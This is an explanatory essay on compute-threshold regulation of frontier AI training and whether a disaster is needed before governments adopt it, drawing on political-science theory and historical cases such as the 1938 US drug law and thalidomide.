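# When governments would adopt compute-based oversight of frontier AI training, and whether a disaster must come first

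## What compute-based oversight is and what it asks of governments

Compute-based oversight is a way of regulating artificial intelligence in which governments decide how closely to supervise a developer based on the computing power, or "compute", used to train its model. Compute is counted in arithmetic operations. A developer whose training run exceeds a set number of operations, called the training-compute threshold, may have to report the run, open the model to outside testers, ask for permission, or stop. The rules are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. The European Union's AI Act contains such a threshold, as did a United States executive order that President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025. Researchers disagree about whether governments would go much further without a disaster first,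 meaning an event that causes many deaths or very large damage. The answer depends a good deal on which requirements a government would be adopting.

### Training, chips and the FLOP count

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer's software feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, measures the error in the network's prediction of the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. After trillions of tokens, the network can write code and answer questions. Developers call this long phase pretraining. The shorter phases that follow are fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model for users is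 called inference.

All of this is arithmetic, and it runs on specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). A frontier run needs thousands of them, linked together in a data centre with ample power and cooling. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. Thresholds for models are nearly always set by the total number of operations.

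A rough estimate of that distance needs only two facts about a model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to predict the token (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out the corrections afterwards. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, as an approximation for large language models in which every parameter is used for every token.

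Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times the figure for its predecessor GPT-2. GPT-4's figure is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 of the revoked American order, so the model would have brought its developer extra duties under the EU rule but not under the American one.

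A regulator can also estimate compute from the hardware. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. An H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes in its examples that a run uses half of the peak. On those figures, 10,000 H100s would take about 84 days to train the model above. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would point to an error or to something the developer had left out. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30%, and an error of that size in either direction would still leave the example between the two thresholds.

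Which compute counts toward the total matters more. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. When it trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, it may also leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer can therefore report a small total for a model that has much of the larger model's ability.

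### Why regulators reach for compute

AI development needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone who has them can copy, whereas compute is hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the standard case for governing compute on four properties. Large-scale compute is detectable, since a frontier run occupies thousands of chips and draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can deny a buyer chips far more easily than ideas. It is quantifiable, as the arithmetic above shows. It also comes from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten,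 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Belfield finds this chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials, where each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A reporting rule relies mainly on compute being measurable, since a company that intends to comply only has to calculate how much its training run uses. When a government wants to stop a run that a developer is determined to carry out, it becomes important that access to chips can be denied and that few companies supply them. Much of the enthusiasm for compute-based oversight comes from these stronger uses, which no government has yet applied to its own developers' training runs.

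Any compute-based rule has two practical advantages. First, developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Belfield regards this as the main reason governments use compute as a proxy for capability. Second, the rule would burden few companies. Belfield expects only a handful to be capable of frontier runs, and each to attempt one only once or twice a year, with compliance costs that are small compared with the cost of the run.

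### How good a proxy it is

Compute is a stand-in for capability, and capability is a stand-in for danger. Both links are loose.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, the finding that a network's average prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together. Particular skills improve less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that the scores of later versions jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way the tests count right answers. Either way, Erben and colleagues conclude that compute helps to predict results averaged over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single one. Regulators, however, worry about particular abilities, such as helping someone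 build a biological weapon. A narrow model can also be very good at one thing with little compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

Four technical trends loosen the link further, and they do so in different ways.

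Each year, algorithmic progress reduces the compute developers need to reach a given capability, so they can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold.

Inference scaling improves a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, after its training compute has been counted. A developer can have the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it runs. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but he is right that the EU threshold, the revoked American threshold and the emerging British arrangements don't count inference compute.

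Reinforcement learning changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used roughly 20% of its compute for training after the pretraining phase, by an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, and they admit that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a shift. The EU's definition covers cumulative training compute, so in principle the developer must still count this later training. But a modest amount of it can improve specific skills a great deal, and two models with the same total may differ widely. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks this could make nearly every existing frontier rule a poor fit. He was writing in early 2025, when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, though he noted that the reports were disputed. His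 argument depends only on the weaker claim that pretraining is no longer the only way to improve models, which seems secure.

Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites or over ordinary consumer chips, doesn't change the total FLOP but makes the run harder to find. It weakens reporting rules only slightly, because an honest developer can still calculate the total, but it is a much bigger problem for rules that depend on finding dishonest developers.

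Researchers disagree about how useful compute thresholds are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts the literature into three camps: those who support the thresholds if governments design them well, those who would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker is a sceptic, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that any threshold draws attention to what officials can measure, even when some of the risk lies elsewhere.

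Some of the disagreement seems to come from different ideas of what a threshold is for. If it is meant to help a regulator identify the most advanced current models, algorithmic progress does limited damage, because the leading companies have tended to use their efficiency gains to train still larger models. Heim and colleagues argue that a small number of actors will build the most capable models as long as more compute keeps producing better ones. A threshold with this purpose can even rise. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to move from 10^25 to 10^26 so that officials can concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. If the threshold is instead meant to keep everyone away from a fixed dangerous capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve, and each cut covers more developers, whose facilities are smaller and less conspicuous.

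Compute does the first job reasonably well. *The role of compute thresholds* recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, where some mistakes are tolerable. A developer whose harmless model is caught loses some time on paperwork and tests. If the filter misses a dangerous model, officials may have another route, as they do in the EU, where the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even when it falls below the threshold. Mistakes are far more serious when training runs above the threshold are banned. Advocates of a pause accept that compute is an indirect measure and prefer it anyway. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose, so a limit needs an objective trigger that applies early and that regulators can revise quickly.

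### Four levels of oversight

"Compute-based oversight" covers a range of measures that have little in common politically beyond the FLOP count. It helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What the state must learn | Who carries the burden | Legal power it needs | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Who is training a large model, how large, and when | A few developers, sometimes also cloud companies | A duty to notify, with penalties for silence | Easy if it rests on an executive order, harder under a statute |
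| 2. Outside audit and testing | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The same developers, and the testers | Access to documents and models, and fines | Usually takes new legislation, though a lack of staff can empty it |
| 3. Permission before training or release | Whether a run or a release is safe enough to go ahead | Developers, investors and waiting customers | A licensing law with the power to refuse | Takes repeal, against officials and licence-holders who may defend the system |
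| 4. Verified limits on training | Where the large clusters of AI chips are, at home and abroad, and what runs on them | Developers, data centres, chip makers and other states | A domestic ban and an international agreement with inspections | Any party can leave, but rivals would notice and respond |

The last column is the least certain. The only clear test of reversal is for reporting. The American order of 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, but Caputo notes that many of the rules the order had called for stayed in place until the agencies could withdraw them. The entries for the other levels are inferences from legal form, and an actual repeal might go quite differently.

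Reporting requires little of a government that trusts companies to comply. Under the EU AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the final pretraining run starts. They suggest a first notice when the company commits its chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. Ensuring that every developer reports is harder. It could mean requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act gives anyone the authority to demand this. A government that starts with reporting may therefore need further powers to make it work well.

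To test models, governments need evaluators as well as legal powers. According to its guidelines, the Commission can use EU law from August 2026 to request information, evaluate models itself, demand safety measures or a recall from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also acknowledges that the field of external evaluators is still developing and that its methods may at first be inconsistent. Every model above the threshold adds to the testers' workload, which Erben and colleagues give as one reason to raise the threshold. Developers also have to give outsiders access that could expose their trade secrets.

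A recall lets officials act against a model that is already on the market, while a permission system requires their approval before a company can proceed. Belfield describes how existing duties could grow into such a system. The duty to give notice of a training run would become a duty to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a "safety case" like those for nuclear power stations. That could in time become a requirement for prior approval, which regulators already impose on rocket launches. Regulators could also require a second approval before release. As an incentive, he proposes allowing large concentrations of advanced chips only for companies that submit to oversight. He also thinks that sharing a risk assessment would add little burden, since companies plan such runs carefully anyway. That may be true of the paperwork, but a company with thousands of expensive chips standing idle would probably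 worry more about delay and the chance of refusal.

A further weakness of requiring permission to train is that there is not yet a model to examine. Erben and colleagues warn that what a developer can supply at that stage may be of limited use for judging risk, so officials would have to rely on plans, forecasts and the FLOP count, which is an imperfect proxy for risk. Officials deciding whether to permit a release can use tests of the actual model, but that decision comes too late if the danger is that someone steals the model, or comes from what the model does inside the company.

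Verified limits differ from the other forms of oversight because they require a government to find out what other countries are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals would ban training above a set threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of those four also set a lower threshold, at 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP, above which a run needs monitoring or a licence. To enforce any such ban, governments would have to keep known data centres within the rules, track every new chip from the factory, and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think outside researchers may be unable to trace the owners of about a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips.

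How hard a compute limit is to verify depends on where it is set. Under the Commission's assumptions about the H100, 10,000 of those chips would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while 1,000 could reach 10^24 in just over three weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can usually detect a facility of 10,000 such chips if nobody is hiding it, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A strict limit is therefore the hardest to verify, but a lenient one would allow models much larger than GPT-4. No state would want to bind itself without some confidence that its rivals had done the same, which national legislation alone cannot provide.

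Each level of oversight requires more of a government than the one before. Reporting takes some staff time at a few rich companies, and a later government can drop it. Testing needs a budget and a legal right of entry. A licensing law lets officials delay some of the most valuable projects in the economy, and a verified limit requires a country to give up something its rivals may be pursuing. The threshold also matters, since a licence that only two companies ever need might meet less resistance than a testing duty that covers fifty. But political resistance generally rises with the level, so whether governments would adopt oversight needs a separate answer for each of the four. A parliament may accept reporting in an ordinary year because hardly anyone objects, but that is only weak evidence that it would ever vote for a licence or a limit. Likewise, a disaster might be necessary for limits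 but not for reporting.

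## How a crisis turns into law, and what it would mean to need one

Political scientists have studied the link between crises and laws for about half a century, mostly in the United States and in domestic fields such as health care, transport, pollution and nuclear power. Their evidence is relevant to the first three levels of oversight, which a country can adopt by itself, but much less so to verified limits on training, which also depend on other governments.

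### Problems, proposals and politics

The most widely used account comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on federal health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent "streams". The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe need action. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists develop over years whether or not anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections and pressure from organised interests. Major change becomes possible when, at the same time, a problem is pressing, a workable proposal exists and politicians have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting.

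Someone has to use the policy window, and Kingdon calls that person a "policy entrepreneur", meaning a legislator, official or campaigner who attaches a proposal to the problem while people are paying attention. Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes an analyst from Kingdon's book who compared such people to surfers, who will miss the big wave if they aren't ready to paddle when it arrives.

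On this account, the time between an event and a law depends mainly on the work people did beforehand. A law can follow within weeks or months if a proposal is already finished, but otherwise it may never come. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone uses them. A government that wanted a reporting rule after a shock could copy the European threshold almost word for word. If it wanted verified limits, it would have to settle how inspectors should find and monitor chips in other countries, and the window might well close before it did.

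Kingdon's account does not require a disaster. A worsening statistic, such as the crime rate, can open a window. So can a change of government or national mood, according to a summary of his book by the Commons Social Change Library, a resource site for campaigners.

### Events that seize attention

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who has done much of the later work on the idea, thinks this is too broad. In his conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he includes only events with a definite time and place. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, causes harm or suggests future harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. He says "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards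 how much attention an event has drawn.

Birkland has argued that the effects of such an event show up within about two years, though some fade much faster and others last much longer. Both sides know that the period is short, so those who want change hurry to link their proposal to the event, while their opponents try to delay until people start thinking about costs. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, environmental groups testified in Congress more often than before and mentioned particular spills by name. Oil companies testified less often, and when they did, they talked about spills in general.

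An event also does less to settle what went wrong than Birkland once believed. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and poorly funded schools. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which it had the power to legislate. An AI disaster would probably start a similar argument. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down hospitals, some legislators would blame the developer's security, while others would blame the hospitals' old software or the country that sheltered the criminals. Only some of these diagnoses lead to a rule about training compute, so a disaster could easily produce an AI law that had nothing to do with compute.

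### How attention fades, and what it leaves behind

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is serious and remains largely unsolved. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. At first, the problem exists but few people notice it. The public then discovers it with alarm and becomes enthusiastic about solving it, increasingly recognizes what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. In the long final stage, the issue still gets some attention, but less than before.

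A law's chances seem best in the second stage. But Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) points out that Downs never made clear whether governments act before or after people realise the costs. The order matters because, if the government has already acted, the surge of interest leaves behind an agency with staff, a budget and groups that depend on it, and these remain when the public loses interest.

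Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting each body that the government created, replaced or abolished. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came either when public concern was at its highest or just after. In the areas that allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Much of the later activity involved replacing existing bodies. In commerce, for example, replacements made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Because the changes are grouped by decade, the data can't show how many months separate an event from a law, and some reorganisations change little more than a body's name. Still, the pattern suggests that an early, modest law matters because it gives later governments something to rebuild.

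Downs's third stage is probably a greater threat to a licensing system than to a reporting rule, because companies would tell legislators how much licensing delays would cost them while the bill was still being drafted.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observe that policy in most fields changes very little for long periods and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. They insist that a theory has to explain both the stable periods and the sudden changes, and their research typically follows an issue for about fifty years. During the stable periods, a small circle of agencies, committees and companies controls a subject and presents it in a favourable light. When outsiders start to pay attention, most of that attention is critical, and it can break the circle's control.

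On this account, the time between an event and a law varies. Pressure may build for decades and then produce a law within months of a minor event, or with no obvious event at all. Years without legislation on a subject are therefore weak evidence that none is coming, or that only a disaster could bring it about.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

"It will take a disaster" can mean at least three things, and different evidence counts against each.

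| Claim | What it implies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster is necessary | No such law passes unless a disaster has come first | One law of that kind with no disaster before it |
| A disaster is sufficient | Every disaster of the relevant kind brings such a law | One disaster that no such law followed |
| A disaster raises the probability or strength of a law | Laws are more frequent, or stricter, after disasters than in comparable quiet periods | A comparison that finds them no more frequent and no stricter |

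A single counterexample can refute the claim that a disaster is sufficient for a law, or the claim that one is necessary, but not the claim that disasters make laws more likely. In an invented example, a researcher divides the history of several technologies into 440 five-year periods. Disasters occur in 40 of them, and a law follows in 10 of those 40. Governments pass 20 laws in the 400 quiet periods. Disasters are then not sufficient, since no law followed three quarters of them, and not necessary, since 20 of the 30 laws came without one. But a law is five times as likely after a disaster (25%) as in a quiet period (5%).

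No AI disaster preceded the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, so a disaster is not strictly necessary for governments to adopt reporting requirements. This example doesn't show that they would require permission to train or impose verified limits without one. No compute-based law does either of these things, so testing the claim for those measures requires using cases from other technologies and defending the comparison.

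It also matters to define a shock in advance. Birkland can judge how "focal" an event was only by its effects, which is reasonable for his purposes but would make it impossible to refute the claim that a law needs a shock. Someone who searches the years before a law passed for anything that might count as a shock will nearly always find something. Researchers can avoid this by judging events by deaths and damage alone.

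People who say that a disaster is needed may mean that without one a law is too unlikely to plan around, or that it would come too late to matter. Few of them would probably defend the stricter claim that no law could pass without a disaster. How necessary a disaster is depends on the deadline. It might be unnecessary for a licensing law by 2050 but close to necessary for one by 2028, and someone who worries about the next few generations of models would care mostly about 2028.

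### Two biases in the evidence

Comparing rates requires a list of disasters and quiet periods chosen without regard to what followed. Most of the cases people cite were not chosen this way. Writers remember the disasters that led to famous laws, because the law made the case worth telling. In the invented example, a book about the ten laws that followed disasters would leave out the 30 disasters that led to no law and the 20 laws that passed in quiet times. Its readers might conclude that disasters are both necessary and sufficient for passing laws.

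Birkland's research is less exposed to this problem than a collection of famous cases. His book *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including events that changed little. He recorded how many people each event killed, how much property it destroyed and how many people it might have affected. He used these figures to explain how much attention an issue received afterwards, not whether a law passed. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland concludes that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. This is good evidence that disasters attract attention to an issue, but several more steps are needed before that attention produces a law.

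The other bias is that a disaster often gets the credit for something already under way. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act 45 days after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and Birkland notes that many, if not most, of its provisions had been on conservative wish lists for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was not created until more than a year later. The attacks did help, by giving old proposals a majority they had lacked. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 is a clearer case of undeserved credit. Baumgartner and Jones found that the American nuclear industry's protected position in Washington had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident that many people believe ended the industry's growth.

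Suppose, in the invented example, that four of the ten laws that followed disasters would have passed anyway. Without the disasters, the 40 periods would have produced four laws, a rate of 10% instead of the 5% found in quiet periods. The disasters therefore multiplied the chance of a law by two and a half, not by five. To identify those four laws, a historian has to check how far each bill had got the day before the disaster.

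Other errors understate the effect of disasters. A researcher who stops counting after two years will miss slower consequences. Kingdon also observed that people may dismiss one event as a fluke but see a trend in two close together, so a disaster that seems to have produced nothing may have made a law more likely after the next one.

### A window opened by a product

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within about two months. No disaster was involved, but officials could try the chatbot themselves. This fits Kingdon's broad idea of a focusing event, which includes a policymaker's own experience. It fits Birkland's idea only if an event can qualify by suggesting future harm.

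Even so, the political response was quick. Thousands of people signed open letters about the risks of AI. President Biden issued the executive order with the 10^26 reporting threshold eleven months after the release, and the EU's AI Act entered into force nine months later. Both came within the two years in which Birkland would look for an effect.

ChatGPT's influence differs between the two. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so ChatGPT's release explains at most the changes legislators made afterwards, such as stronger rules for general-purpose models. In the United States, the President could act without Congress and so avoided its many veto points, the places in the lawmaking process where one actor can stop a measure. This made the order fast to adopt but also easy for his successor to revoke. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department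 set up at about the same time to test models, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Peters and Hogwood counted many replacements of this kind in their data.

Governments did not adopt more ambitious measures. In March 2023 one of the open letters called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no government imposed one. Britain's international summit at Bletchley Park that November ended with a non-binding declaration. Someone who believes that strict limits require a disaster could point out that nobody had died. Kingdon might have pointed out that the letter included no worked-out method for checking whether developers had stopped, in their own country or anywhere else. The pause lacked both a disaster and a finished proposal, so we can't tell from its failure which one it needed more.

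## Technology laws that followed disasters

Six well-documented cases show how far plans for new rules had got before a disaster or attack, and what happened to them afterwards. Because all six ended in new rules, they can't show how often disasters fail to produce any, but they do show what else was in place when rules followed and how strong those rules were. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 matter most because they required companies to submit a product for approval before selling it, which is the nearest domestic parallel to level 3, permission before training or release. The other four cases are mainly relevant to reporting, inspection and building a regulator.

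### The sulfanilamide poisonings and the drug law of 1938

The US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let companies sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary at the Department of Agriculture, which then ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), set out to replace the act. His drafters had to work within the existing framework, in which the FDA looked for violations after a product was on sale. One of them, the law professor David Cavers, later wrote a history of the bill, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939). He thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, if anyone could make it work, but the bill's troubles convinced him that Congress would not have accepted anything so ambitious.

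Even the milder bill took five years to pass. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already oversaw advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA from regulating it. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticides, wanted judges to be able to overrule the Agriculture Department's limits on poisons. Newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising revenue and hardly covered the bill, and President Roosevelt never made it a priority. The Senate passed a version in 1935, but the House killed the bill in June 1936 by rejecting a compromise on advertising, 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, and the House did not act on it that year.

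In September 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and its laboratory checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports more than 100 deaths across 15 states. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, published in The Scientist, counts 71 adults and 34 children. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, estimated at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90.

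Selling the mixture had been legal. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which means a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol. The agency sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

Senator Royal Copeland, the main bill's sponsor, soon introduced a short separate bill to prohibit the sale of a new drug across state lines unless experts already recognised it as safe or the Secretary of Agriculture had found it "not unsafe". The Senate passed the short bill without debate in May 1938, and a House committee wrote a similar clause into the main bill. Roosevelt signed that bill on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known.

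FDA's *Part II*, the agency's own history of the act, credits the public outcry over the poisonings with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the whole bill through Congress. The evidence for the reshaping is very good. None of the earlier versions included approval before sale, and the drafters' instructions in 1933 had confined them to the existing framework. The evidence that the bill needed the outcry to pass is weaker. Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and Ballentine says most of the arguments were over by 1937, although Congress had stalled. The dispute over advertising ended in March 1938 because the FTC won it through a separate act. The apple growers kept fighting after the deaths and won a House vote on 1 June. Only a compromise between the two chambers kept their clause from crippling the law.

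The case also fits the usual story about disasters less well than its fame suggests. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a "tragedy narrative" common among scholars, in which a dramatic event stirs up the public and the outcry drives elected officials to regulate. Cavers remembered no such outcry, and suspected that months later only a small fraction of Americans knew there was a new law. He credited the law to FDA officials, a few stubborn legislators and national women's organisations, which had followed the bill for years. The disaster seems to have mattered mainly to people who were already paying attention.

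An earlier mass poisoning did not change public policy, although its cause was clear and the harm was enormous. In 1930 contaminated Jamaica ginger, a medicine that people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of Americans. An association of victims claimed 30,000 members, yet the men responsible at first received only fines and probation. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* attributes the lack of policy change to the fact that neighbours, and even some of the victims, blamed the drinkers. The drinkers lacked the sympathy given to children whose doctors had prescribed them medicine for a sore throat, and they had no bill already waiting in Congress.

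### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

The next big change to American drug law began with hearings on drug prices, which Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. His 1961 bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years and prove that new drugs worked. The 1938 law covered only safety. The industry and its allies in the Senate fought the bill hard, and by mid-1962 a committee had removed the patent clause and weakened much of the rest.

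Thalidomide was a sedative sold widely in Europe from the late 1950s. More than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, were born with severe deformities after their mothers took it early in pregnancy. Few American women were affected because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, never approved the drug. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency acted. Each time the deadline approached, Kelsey told the manufacturer that its data were incomplete, which restarted the clock. Meanwhile, the manufacturer gave the drug to more than a thousand American doctors as an "experimental" product, which the law allowed with little supervision. The FDA traced 17 affected births in the United States.

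In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*, a review of how drug regulation evolved, credits the news reports with arousing public support for stronger rules. Congress restored and strengthened the safety provisions but not the patent clause, and President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October, less than three months after the article. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get consent from the people they tested it on. The industry accepted the parts of the bill that resembled a response to thalidomide and kept control over prices, which it cared about most.

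*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson 2024), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the 1962 amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy and have led to deaths ever since because companies developed fewer useful drugs. The essay is partly right about prevention, because thalidomide was an effective sedative that would have passed the amendments' effectiveness test, and the existing safety review had already kept it off the American market. But the new controls on trials did close the gap through which the drug had reached American patients. It is much harder to judge whether the law has caused more deaths than it prevented, because that depends on guesses about drugs that nobody developed.

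Thalidomide injured hundreds of babies in Britain, far more than in the United States. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of a single drug, recounts that the British government responded by setting up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a system of "yellow cards" on which doctors reported bad reactions. Companies submitted new drugs to the committee voluntarily, and Parliament did not pass a licensing law until 1968. The United States acted faster, and the bill already before Congress and an agency with 24 years' experience of reviewing drugs seem to explain this better than the amount of harm does.

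### What approval before sale is a precedent for

Under the 1938 clause, a company could sell a new drug if the government did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for more time. The company first had to submit full reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods, samples and proposed label. Officials could refuse if the tests were inadequate or if there was too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. The 1962 amendments reversed the default, keeping a drug off the market until the FDA approved it.

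An AI licensing law would also have to either set a deadline for reviews or leave them open-ended. An understaffed regulator working to a deadline would let most models through unexamined. Without a deadline, it would delay every company in the queue, and companies would fight the law harder.

Requiring approval can also produce knowledge. Lietzan (2019) writes that one benefit of the FDA's powers over new drugs is that companies have to generate high-quality evidence about treatments. A developer that needed permission to release a model would likewise have a reason to pay for safety studies it might otherwise skip.

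Drug approval is only a partial parallel for level 3, though, because it covers only release. The drug already exists when officials decide, and they can look at what it did to animals and patients. Permission to train is closer to the part of the 1962 amendments that let the FDA demand the results of earlier tests before a company tried a drug on people. Even then, officials could examine the drug itself, whereas officials deciding whether to allow a training run would have no trained model to examine. Drug law also applies to any new drug, however small its maker, while a compute threshold would exempt most of the AI industry.

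Rules that legislators write after a disaster can last a long time. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress hastily adopted animal testing in 1938 and that drug development has been stuck with it since, although animals are poor predictors of human reactions. Congress may deserve less of the blame, because the application requirements Cavers lists call for "investigations" of safety without naming a method, but the agency had to use the methods it had. Officials licensing AI models a few months after a disaster would also have to rely on the tests that already existed, and companies would then build their development around passing them.

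The politics were easier in 1938 partly because the approval clause applied only to new drugs and left alone the products companies were already selling. This may help explain why the Senate passed it without debate. A licence for future frontier models would also spare existing ones, but AI investors are paying largely for future models, so they would have a great deal to lose from the start.

### The Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act

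In the mid-1950s American airliners often flew through airspace where no controller tracked them and pilots relied on seeing each other. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The government already knew that the system was out of date, and President Eisenhower had commissioned a plan to modernise it a few months earlier. After the collision, the government funded radar and controllers, and in 1957 Congress created a temporary board to modernise the airways.

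The larger reform, a single independent agency in charge of the airspace, took longer. Eisenhower's adviser recommended one in May 1957, but it would take power from the Commerce Department, which housed the civil aviation authority, and from the armed forces, which controlled much of their own traffic. In April and May 1958, military jets hit airliners over Nevada and Maryland, killing 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the Maryland collision. Eisenhower endorsed the idea in June and signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision and three months after the one over Maryland.

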